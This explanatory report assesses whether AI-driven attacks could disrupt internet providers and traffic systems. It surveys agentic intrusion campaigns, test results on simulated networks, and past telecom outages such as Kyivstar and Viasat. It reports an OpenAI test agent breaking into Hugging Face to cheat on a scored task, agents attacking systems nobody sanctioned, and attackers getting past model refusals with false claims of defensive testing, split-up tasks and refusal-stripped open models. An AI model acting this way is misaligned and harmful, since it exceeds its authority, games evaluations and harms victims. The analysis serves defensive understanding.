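# Could AI-driven malware disrupt internet providers and traffic control? Mechanisms, precedents and consequences

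## The systems at risk and what it means for AI to drive an attack

An internet service provider is a company that connects homes, firms and mobile phones to the internet. Traffic control is the equipment and staff that keep cars, trains and aircraft safely apart, through road signals, railway signalling and air traffic control. Both depend on networked computers, which exposes them to hackers, and some hackers now hand part of their work to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, making a plan, acting on it and using the result to choose its next action. AI-driven malware is hostile software, or a hostile operation, in which a model chooses some or all of the actions during the attack.

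Whether such an agent could disable an internet provider or a city's traffic signals, alone or with light human direction, depends at least as much on the equipment as on the model's skill. The equipment varies widely in how hard it is to reach, break and repair.

### Inside an internet provider

Each customer has a router, a small box that the provider often owns and can usually update remotely. A line connects the router to local equipment that combines the neighbourhood's traffic and sends it on to the core network. The core consists of a fairly small number of very large machines, kept in guarded buildings, and nearly all traffic passes through them. In a mobile network, the core also tracks which mast each phone is near so that it can route calls to that phone.

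Two other parts, the subscriber database and the management systems, carry no customer traffic but are among the most valuable to an intruder. The subscriber database records who the customers are and what they pay for, and in a mobile network it also holds the secret keys that prove a SIM card is genuine. If it fails, phones cannot connect even when every mast is working. Engineers use the management systems to configure everything else, so someone who controls them can change thousands of machines at once.

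Providers also rely on systems that connect them to the rest of the world. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no central record of routes, so each depends on its neighbours' announcements. If a provider stops announcing its addresses, it can't be reached from the rest of the internet, even if all its cables are intact. A DNS failure is less complete, but it looks the same to most customers because nothing opens even though the connection still works.

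"Taking down a provider" can therefore describe outages that differ in scale and in how they are repaired. A fault in the core or the management systems can cut off a whole country in minutes, and engineers may be able to reverse it from one building. A ruined home router cuts off only one household, but somebody has to replace each router.

### Office computers and industrial ones

Most of an internet provider's machines are similar to office computers. Pumps, breakers and signals run on industrial control systems, which are computers that operate physical equipment, and their owners manage them differently. NIST, the US standards agency, compares the two kinds of system in its 2023 guide to securing "operational technology", the broader term for computers that sense or change something in the physical world.

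In an office, the main concern is protecting data, and restarting a faulty machine is routine. In an industrial plant, human safety comes first and keeping the process running comes second. Restarting a machine may not be possible, and engineers often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while industrial equipment lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. Some of this industrial equipment runs operating systems that their makers no longer patch, and many older devices lack encryption or even password protection.

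That sometimes makes intrusion easy, but the same guide also describes obstacles for an intruder: proprietary protocols, custom software, and networks that take a control engineer to understand. Old, unusual systems also used to be isolated. NIST warns that they are becoming less so as owners replace proprietary links with ordinary internet technology and add remote access.

These systems rely mainly on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level, and the PLC compares the reading with a target set by an engineer and starts a pump if the level is low. The PLC repeats this in cycles that range from milliseconds to minutes. It needs no person and often no control room, so cutting off the control room does not by itself stop the pump. An intruder can change what the machinery does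 by altering the PLC's program or target, which is how the Stuxnet worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges.

Larger systems add a control centre on top. In NIST's railway example, the centre collects the status of trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines, and can order a train to stop before it enters a flooded or occupied section. A report that hackers have "hit the railway" may therefore concern the ticket machines or the signals that prevent collisions, and an attack on the signals would be far more dangerous.

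Where a fault could kill someone, designers usually add a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, used only to bring the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. Traditionally, this system had no connection to the main controls. Some newer designs let the two communicate, which is convenient for operators but removes part of the protection. A traffic-signal cabinet contains a simpler version called a conflict monitor, which forces the lights to a safe state, usually flashing red, if they show a dangerous combination.

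Nearly all of these systems depend on satellite signals. Aircraft and many railways use them to establish position. Many mobile masts use them to keep time, because neighbouring masts on the same frequency have to transmit in step, and some traffic lights set their clocks by them so that a row of junctions changes in sequence. The signals arrive by radio and are very faint, so somebody with a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing) without breaking into a computer.

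### Malware, and the difference between theft and stoppage

Malware, as NIST most often defines it, is software or firmware meant to do something unauthorised that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. A wiper destroys data or software so that machines stop working. A botnet is many compromised devices under common control. Cisco's *What Is the Difference* explains that each infected device connects back to a central server, whose operator can order them all to flood a target with traffic. The categories overlap, since a worm can build a botnet or deliver a wiper. In the largest attack people fear from AI, an agent would control a botnet that spans the whole internet.

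*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 82 percent of the intrusions defenders detected in 2025 used no malware. Many intruders log in with a stolen password instead. A useful definition of AI-driven malware therefore has to include intrusion operations as well as malicious programs.

The three harms in NIST's definition have different effects, though headlines call them all a "hack". Loss of confidentiality means someone has read or copied information without permission. Loss of integrity means someone has altered it without permission. Loss of availability means the service has stopped. A spy who copies call records from a provider wants the network to keep working, and customers notice nothing. A wiper in the same network can leave them unable to phone for an ambulance.

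A spy who has an engineer's password for the management systems could use it to shut equipment down as well as to steal data. A successful theft is therefore good evidence that intruders can get in, but weak evidence that they can stop a service or keep it stopped, or that they would want to.

### Four degrees of autonomy

"AI attack" is as loose a term as "hack". Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from a security company, sorts cases by how much the AI does, from producing a file that a human then uses to carrying out the intrusion while the human only sets the destination. Adding the possibility that no human set the destination gives four degrees:

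1. **Writing code.** The model produces the tools and people do the rest. Example: VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework that its developer built mostly with AI.
2. **Advising an operator.** The model helps during the attack and a person directs it. Example: the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025–2026.
3. **Running an intrusion to a human's goal.** The person names the target, and the agent works out and takes the steps. Example: the espionage campaign that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025.
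4. **Choosing the goal itself.** There is no clean example. The nearest is an OpenAI test agent that picked its own victim in July 2026.

Malware is AI-driven only if a model takes part in decisions while the malware runs. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) makes the same distinction. Using AI only to write the code is not enough, so VoidLink, which was written with AI but ran without it, does not qualify.

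The other boundaries are less clear. LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team linked with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28, requested commands from a publicly hosted language model and ran them without an operator reading them first, so it behaved differently on each machine. But its developers had written the prompts in advance, which left little to the model, so LameHug is closer to AI giving advice than to an agent running an intrusion. CSIS reports that the security firm CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness. In the Mexican case, CSIS holds that a single operator directed every stage, while Sophos counts parts of the campaign as AI-orchestrated. Both can be right, since an operator can hand one stage of a break-in to AI and keep control of the others.

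The 2025 espionage campaign is a clearer case of AI driving an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Claude scanned the victims' systems, broke in through a public web server, collected credentials and used them to move further inside, deciding what to probe next without waiting for instructions. Human operators supplied the strategy and directed the final download of the data. Sophos reports about thirty targets, including critical infrastructure. Dozens of medium-risk users each employed about as many techniques, but this campaign differed in the software around the model, which let it chain the steps together.

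A year later the human role had shrunk again. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches widely used software for security fixes, infers the flaw from each fix, then writes and launches an attack. Google's analysts found no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. The victims appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites. People still built the system and started it, so this is an intrusion in pursuit of a human's goal, at the most autonomous end of that category. Two earlier judgments were reasonable before November 2026 but are now out of date. CSIS had called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", and the International AI Safety Report had identified no real-world attack carried out end to end by AI, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from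 the world's biggest AI risk review*.

Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) describes the closest case to an agent choosing its own goal. OpenAI was testing an agent on a set of hacking problems. The agent worked out that another company, Hugging Face, held the answers, got onto the internet and broke in to cheat. It was told to score well, but nobody told it to attack Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but that the model had not developed malicious goals of its own.

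Most of the intrusions that investigators have described publicly involve a model that advised an operator or carried out the break-in toward a goal set by a human, partly because those are the cases worth describing. But among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Guru and colleagues found that far more had used the model to develop malware (560) than to move through a victim's network (54). The sample covers only one company's models and only accounts with enough detail to classify. It cannot include people who ran open-weight models, whose files anybody can download, on their own machines.

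### Five conditions for a damaging attack

Even a highly autonomous AI-driven attack must meet five conditions to do serious harm to any of these systems. It has to get in, understand the equipment, cause physical effects or disrupt service, persist after it is discovered, and have the computing power to run the model.

The evidence about AI is strongest for gaining access to systems, which is what most of the cases above show. Understanding the equipment is a separate problem. An internet provider's management system resembles others that appear many times in a model's training data, whereas a pumping station may run a program that one contractor wrote for that site fifteen years ago. Even an attacker who understands the equipment may fail to disrupt it, because a safety system may override a false command and staff may be able to operate the equipment by hand.

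How long the damage lasts matters as much as whether it happens. If engineers can restore a saved configuration, the outage may last only an afternoon. If the attack has ruined the devices, somebody has to travel to each one. NIST notes that industrial components can be isolated and take extensive effort to reach.

Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it and runs on almost anything, but malware driven by a capable language model needs powerful hardware. Check Point Research describes two ways to supply it. The malware can contact a model elsewhere, which keeps it small but makes it dependent on a connection that defenders may spot or cut. Or it can carry a model with it, which removes that dependence but makes the malware very large. Sophos describes one ready-made package of model and software that is just under the 4-gigabyte limit for a Windows program, and knew of no real attack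 that had used such a package. A typical home router or PLC has far too little memory for one. In practice the model will usually run on a server, so an agent that knocks out the internet provider between itself and the server loses access to the model that makes its decisions.

Attackers can get around the cost, though not that last difficulty. They can rent servers and run an open-weight model, whose maker cannot cut them off. They can also steal computing capacity. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent designed to run a full attack without human intervention and to hijack other people's models. SecurityBrief describes an intrusion, investigated by Google, in which the attacker entered a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested a larger quota of graphics processors.

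## How AI agents carry out intrusions, and how much they do unaided

An AI agent combines a language model, which by itself only produces text, with software that carries out the actions specified in that text. A person supplies a goal. The model writes a plan and a tool call, which is a request for an action such as scanning an address or opening a web page. The surrounding software, or framework, performs the action and returns the result as text. The model uses the result to revise its plan and makes another call. This loop continues until the model's output indicates that the goal has been met, or until the operator runs out of time or money.

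Hackers automated break-ins with scripts long before AI agents existed. A script is a fixed list of steps, and its author has to foresee every way a step might fail. If a page unexpectedly requires a password, the script stops, or moves on to the next address and tries the same thing. An AI agent can use the error message to choose a next step that nobody wrote in advance.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained an unusually full record of an agent doing this. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai connected the DeepSeek model to an open-source framework and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. On 7 May 2026 the agent tried to exploit a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 installations online and picked one that ran a vulnerable version. The attack failed because the installation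 lacked a setting that the flaw depends on.

A script would have stopped there, but the agent reasoned that 84 installations were too few to be worth more effort and looked for another target. It compared how widely ten product families were used, went through recently published attack code in order of popularity, and chose a much more common automation tool, with 25,209 exposed installations in China alone. It sampled about 100 of them, checked about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. Its attempts on those three also failed, because the pages it needed required a login. It then scanned more than 50 others and had not broken into any by the end of the recovered log.

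*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin's RSOC, a university security centre in Texas, reports that the operator sent one instruction and took no further part. Unit 42 more cautiously reports that it recovered no operator input after the first task, which doesn't prove that there was none. It also holds that "the margin of failure was narrow", since targets with weaker settings would have let the agent in. That is probably right, but a login is about the most ordinary protection there is. The session is therefore poor evidence that this agent could have got into a well-run network, though it is good evidence that an agent can replan.

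Long intrusions produce more information than one model can handle, so most recent systems divide the work. A planning agent keeps track of the goal and assigns small tasks to worker agents, which report back. All of them keep written notes so that a later session can continue where an earlier one stopped. The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed worked this way, with Claude running for days across several victims at once.

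### What people still decide

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes that campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's operators chose the targets and had to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen logins to get further into the targets' systems, and the final selection of data to take. Claude worked alone between approvals. In one sequence it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and testing it, while the operator's part took two to ten minutes. In another it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and human review took five to twenty minutes.

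Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That figure measures effort, and humans had a larger share of the important decisions than the remaining 10 to 20 percent, because an operator could end a line of attack by withholding approval. Some of Claude's apparent persistence was ordinary programming in the attackers' own framework, which tracked each intrusion and moved it from one phase to the next.

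A year later, another Chinese group supervised its AI agents less closely. CrowdStrike first identified the group, an espionage team it calls Vapor Panda, in 2021. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the group's use of Artex, an AI-powered tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Vapor Panda paired Artex with DeepSeek and a commercial model, and used it without permission. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), the operator ran many break-ins at once and stepped in only to direct the agents, for example by telling them to extract administrators' passwords or find out which machines had security software. In one intrusion, the agent received a set of authentication keys that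 the victim had not changed since 2022 and used them to read mailboxes. CrowdStrike believes Artex let a small team go after more targets but did not change the group's mission.

The operator of BOSSAI, a network of 12 agents, went further and told the agents not to bother anyone with questions. *BOSSAI*, an investigation that the security company Acronis published in November 2026, traces the system to one person in Taiwan. Some agents built and maintained the servers, and others looked for weaknesses and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Acronis confirmed that they breached universities and emergency-service providers and stole medical and personal data. It found no clear purpose beyond getting into as many places as possible, presumably for money.

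Many attackers still delegate much less to AI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the security company TrendAI's analysis of three operations against Japan. In October 2026 one operator used a platform that divided the entire attack among 44 agents and produced a report in the same format for each of at least 19 organisations. Another personally led a 24-day campaign and used a model to speed up planning and tool writing. The third used AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns with them between January and October. TrendAI describes the third operator as experienced, so the amount of AI in an attack is a poor guide to how dangerous the attacker is.

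In most of these cases, a person still chose the victims and the purpose, and agents did most of the remaining work. Models have started to choose victims too. In the Zhuhai case, the agent decided which product to attack and which of the product's thousands of users to try. But its log contains no sign that the agent had a purpose of its own. It was looking for easier ways to do what the operator had asked.

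### Speed, scale and the number of real victims

Vapor Panda's campaign began on 17 October 2026 and reached more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. They included telecommunications providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, as well as foreign ministries, defence bodies and chip companies. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko (2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*) that an intruder working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, but could exceed 1,500 with Artex. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

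CrowdStrike told Kapko that the group had broken into roughly 140 of the 200, or about 70 percent, counting both confirmed compromises and cases where the evidence gave it moderate confidence. But it confirmed activity after the break-in, such as installing malware and exploring the network, at only nine. The nine are more relevant to whether such a group could disrupt a provider, since disruption requires an intruder to do something once inside. CrowdStrike can't see everything, so the true number may well be higher. The group was engaged in espionage and had no obvious wish to disrupt anything.

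Intrusions have become much cheaper. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites from 25 September. The agents got into about 100 companies for some $5,000 in model fees, or about $50 per break-in. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was quite over. Some of that rise may be due to investigators learning what to look for, but probably not all of it, because the rise is so steep.

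None of the investigators of these campaigns describes a new kind of attack. Meyers told Kapko that only the speed and scale were unfamiliar, and told Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, "It's not magic." TrendAI's researchers say "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", except that attackers can now try thousands at once.

Attacking thousands of targets suits an intruder who will take whatever any of them yields. It's less useful against one particular internet provider or traffic system, because 200 attacks elsewhere do nothing to weaken that target's logins. Speed, however, does help against a single target. Sabin reports Google's finding that one China-linked group, using an automated testing tool, gained deep access to a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes. An alert that somebody reads the next morning is close to useless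 against an intruder that fast.

Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in which a human attacker directed several AI agents through a company's network in under ten hours. The agents mapped internal services, searched the company's code for passwords, and used what they found to reach administrators' credentials. They then tried to change the company's infrastructure settings to leave themselves a hidden way back in. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* reports that an automatic control, which protects code from unapproved changes, stopped them. This blocked the step that would have made the attacker hardest to remove, but it didn't end the intrusion, and the attacker went on to use the company's own AI services.

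### Mistakes

Claude made things up during the 2025 espionage campaign, reporting logins that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models have since completed long attacks on test networks without human help, so the obstacle seems to have shrunk. One likely reason is that a break-in exposes such errors quickly. An invented password fails at the first attempt, and the agent sees the failure and tries something else.

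BOSSAI's mistakes were harder for its operator to catch. The agents produced more data than one person could read, and the weaker models among them hallucinated, especially when handling large amounts of data. The operator also lost some potentially lucrative victims because the agents made decisions on their own. They skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope, and since they had orders not to ask, nobody corrected them.

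The Zhuhai operator emptied folders after use and had switched off one tool's record of its conversations, but still exposed the operation through a careless step. When a Telegram command led the agent to start a file server, the agent started it in the operator's home directory, and anyone on the internet could read the contents. Unit 42 found access keys, target lists, attack scripts and session logs there, and the record of the 7 May session comes from those files.

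Because of these errors, the attackers lost time, targets or secrecy. Similar errors could matter more on industrial equipment, where an agent may not quickly learn that it was wrong. An agent that enters a wrong password gets an error message, but if it misunderstands what a pump controller does, its commands may do nothing or may move the machinery in a way the attacker didn't intend. An agent reading only text from the network might not be able to tell which had happened.

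### Test networks

Real campaigns provide incomplete evidence because investigators see only part of each one and attackers don't publish their failures. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models before and after release, measures the same abilities in controlled conditions. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help.

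Two of its ranges have a known number of steps. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The number of steps matters because each one can fail. An agent that succeeded at each step 95 percent of the time, and could never retry, would finish all 32 steps in only about one run in five. The longer test therefore largely measures the ability to notice a failure and recover from it.

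*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each time the computing power a model could use during an attempt grew by the same factor, its score rose by about the same amount, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A result therefore describes a model at a given computing budget, and an attacker who uses more computing power should expect to get further.

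In testing that AISI reported in May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. No model had finished the industrial range before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the same scores for Mythos Preview. The model completed the industrial attack less often even though it has only seven steps and the corporate one has 32. That fits the idea that industrial equipment is harder for a model to understand, but ten attempts on one industrial range are too little evidence to confirm it.

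In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved a much harder corporate range, which AISI had developed in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Despite its name, Zero Energy is the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in the earlier ranges, planted no weak route for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although more time or different prompting might have helped it.

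Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost about $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the range, so press coverage that set those five months against the five-hour run was comparing building a test with passing one. To get in, both models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

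Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for an intruder, so an agent could fail a hundred times and still succeed, losing only computing time. On a monitored network, each failure may set off an alarm, and staff can then lock the stolen account or disconnect the machine. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would stay hidden, keep its access once people started to fight back, or cause real damage. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no logins, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, so the runs are better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside.

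The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the model had less to navigate but fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a pass shows that a model can do at least this much but not how much more it could do. On present evidence, it would be unwise to assume that an ordinary company network is too complicated for the best models. It is still unclear whether an alert security team would stop them, and this matters more than network complexity for internet providers, which usually have such a team.

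AISI disabled internet access throughout the Zero Energy runs. In other tests during 2026, agents from several laboratories reached real outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. The best-known case is the Hugging Face incident. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents also downloaded unpublished statistics from an Australian government health website. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters off, attempted unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

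### Refusals and open-weight models

AISI also ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and it says the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Companies train their commercial models not to help with attacks, add filters, and watch accounts for abuse. OpenAI gives a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to security users it has approved, and monitors them. The test therefore measured an ability that ordinary subscribers aren't supposed to have access to.

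BOSSAI is the best evidence that such safeguards hinder attackers. Commercial models helped its operator build the infrastructure, but according to Acronis they resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several refused to continue without proof that the work was legal, which they never received. Chinese models also refused, some with explanations of computer-crime law. In the Zhuhai case, OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had responded to repeated attempts by disabling an account it believes belonged to the campaign.

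The safeguards have also failed. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and broke the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The hacker who breached about 100 companies for $5,000 paid for both DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Vapor Panda had a commercial subscription. Acronis doesn't know what BOSSAI's models would have done if the operator had forged a letter of permission, but the 2025 group's false claim worked, so a forged letter might have too.

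An attacker whose requests are refused can switch to an open-weight model. BOSSAI's operator ended up running "abliterated" models locally, which are copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse. No company can then turn down a request, notice a pattern or close an account. But these models were less capable than the commercial ones, and the operator's own machines limited them further. Much of the fabrication and confusion in that campaign came from this forced switch. The refusals made the attacks less effective but did not prevent the confirmed breaches.

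Both cases involved models that are free to download, but the Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek through the company's own online service. DeepSeek could in principle have refused the requests or closed the account. Even a lenient company can be persuaded or compelled to tighten its rules, but this would not restrict a copy running on an attacker's own computer.

The protection that refusals give therefore depends on how far the models that anyone can run lag behind those that companies control. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Forlini that attackers can already find open models of similar capability, which may be harder to set up but cost less. BOSSAI's experience suggests a wider gap, at least for one person with limited hardware. In the Zero Energy results, a model from July failed every run and its successors a few months later passed every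 one, which suggests that even a short lag can matter for now but doesn't protect anyone for long.

Refusals also hinder defenders. When an agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first asked a closed commercial model for help, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. They then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to fend off the attack.

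## Attacks on internet service providers

AI agents broke into several telecommunications companies during 2026, including some of Vapor Panda's targets. No public report describes customers losing service as a result. Providers had already suffered many outages, from their own mistakes and from attacks that people ran by hand, and those outages are the best guide to what an agent would have to do to cause one. How long repairs took depended mostly on which part of the provider had failed.

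| Case | What failed | Time inside beforehand | Who lost service | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon, disclosed 2024 (attack) | Nothing; spies copied data from the core | Over three years in one network | Nobody | No outage, but removing the spies took months |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine, December 2023 (attack) | Core computers | At least seven months | About 24 million mobile customers | Eight days for all services |
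| Viasat, Europe, February 2022 (attack) | Customers' satellite modems | Probably hours | Tens of thousands of customers | Days for the network, weeks for many modems |
| A US provider, October 2023 (attack) | Customers' routers | Unknown | Users of over 600,000 routers | No published date; each router needed replacing |
| Pakistan Telecom, February 2008 (accident) | Routes to YouTube | No intruder | YouTube users in much of the world | About two hours |
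| Orange España, January 2024 (attack) | Records that vouch for routes | Password stolen four months earlier | Number not published | A few hours |

### Spies in the core

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who spied on people through their telephone companies. In December 2024 the White House said the group had entered at least nine American telecoms companies. According to the FBI and CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, the hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which providers carry out for the police. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the FBI's count of targets had reached more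 than 200 American companies and 80 countries. The US National Security Agency (NSA) linked the campaign to several Chinese companies that supply China's security ministry and army.

The hackers worked largely from routers. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from American and allied agencies, describes how they altered routers to keep long-term access and used trusted connections to move between networks. They concentrated on major providers' backbone routers and on the routers that connect providers' networks to their customers', according to a passage of the advisory quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider. Routers are useful for spying because traffic already passes through them, and intruders are hard to detect there because most routers can't run the security software used on office computers. Cisco's researchers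 found that the group had kept its access to one network for more than three years.

Most of the break-ins took little ingenuity, because the hackers used stolen logins and flaws that the makers had already fixed. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the US government had received a warning four years earlier that weaknesses in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation. AI agents are good at finding this sort of weakness.

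Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said that the spies had taken over a single administrator's account at one company, which gave them access to more than 100,000 routers. An account like that can usually change a router's settings as well as read them, so the spies might have been able to cause an outage. Nobody has reported that they tried to switch anything off, and an outage would have alerted the company to their presence.

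Service never stopped, but the companies still had to remove the intruders. Jeff Simon of T-Mobile said that the company removed a compromised system by driving to a nearby data centre and cutting a cable (Shaw, 2026, *Jeff Simon says T-Mobile cut a cable to expel Salt Typhoon*). Other companies took longer. In December 2024 a CISA official would not predict when all the hackers would be gone, and AT&T and Verizon announced only at the end of that month that their networks were clear.

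Some possible routes back in may have stayed open even longer. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a congressional inquiry into three state-owned Chinese carriers that had kept equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States despite federal restrictions. One of their networks appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This is grounds for suspicion but weak evidence that the carrier took part, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners don't know its purpose.

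### Kyivstar: a core wiped

Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, had about 24 million mobile customers and more than a million home internet customers when its network failed on the morning of 12 December 2023. Illia Vitiuk, who then ran the cyber department of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told Reuters that hackers had wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and PCs. A virtual server is a software imitation of a computer, and one physical machine can run dozens of them. Anyone with the right administrator's login can delete thousands of virtual servers remotely.

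Vitiuk attributed the attack to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. The hackers had been inside Kyivstar's systems since at least May and had probably gained full access in November. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said they got in through an employee's compromised account. Vitiuk said the attack was perhaps the first cyberattack to completely destroy the core of a telecoms operator.

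Kyivstar's customers could not roam on other Ukrainian networks. The country's operators had agreed in 2022 to let one another's customers roam, but a roaming phone still needs its home operator to confirm that its SIM card is genuine, and Kyivstar's systems could no longer do that. Many people queued for a rival's SIM card instead. The governor of the Kyiv region said the outage had affected the air-raid alert system in more than 75 settlements, and people who relied on an alert app needed another connection to receive warnings. Vitiuk said the effect on the armed forces was small because they used other means of communication.

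Komarov said the company couldn't counter the attack remotely and had to shut its network down physically to keep the intruders out. The shutdown made the outage worse at first, though it presumably saved some of what was left. Voice calls began to return the next day, and on 20 December Kyivstar said it had restored all its services. The SBU says it helped fend off further attacks during the repair.

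Eight days was a quick recovery for a core that had been "completely destroyed". Most of the damage was to software and data, so engineers could rebuild from a few central sites without visiting thousands of masts. The speed also suggests that usable copies of the most important systems survived, although Kyivstar has not said so in any detail. If the hackers had wiped those copies too, the outage could have lasted far longer.

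### Viasat and the 600,000 routers

An attacker can also disable the equipment in customers' homes rather than the provider's core network. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, customers of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service began to lose their connections. The outage affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia for the attack.

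Viasat's incident report says the hackers broke into the network on the ground and did not interfere with the satellite. They exploited a misconfigured device that let staff log in remotely, then moved to the part of the network that managed customers' modems. From there they sent ordinary management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting essential data in the modems' memory. The security company SentinelOne found a wiper, AcidRain, that it thought had overwritten the data, and Viasat said this was consistent with its own findings. In a 2023 conference talk, Viasat said the hackers got from the first login to the modems in a matter of hours.

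The central network was stable again within days, but offline modems couldn't receive a repair over the network. Viasat said a factory reset could in principle restore them. For many customers a new modem was quicker, and the company had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. In Germany, the wind-turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring of 5,800 turbines, which kept generating power on their own.

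The attack damaged only the consumer part of KA-SAT, which a Eutelsat subsidiary still ran under a temporary arrangement. The hackers did not reach the aircraft and government customers whom Viasat served directly.

The American case was larger and remains less well understood. Between 25 and 27 October 2023, more than 600,000 home and small-office routers belonging to customers of one provider permanently stopped working. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, published its investigation, *The Pumpkin Eclipse*, in May 2024. The report did not name the provider, but journalists identified it as Windstream, which serves many rural areas in the United States. Internet scans showed that about half the modems previously visible on the provider's network had disappeared.

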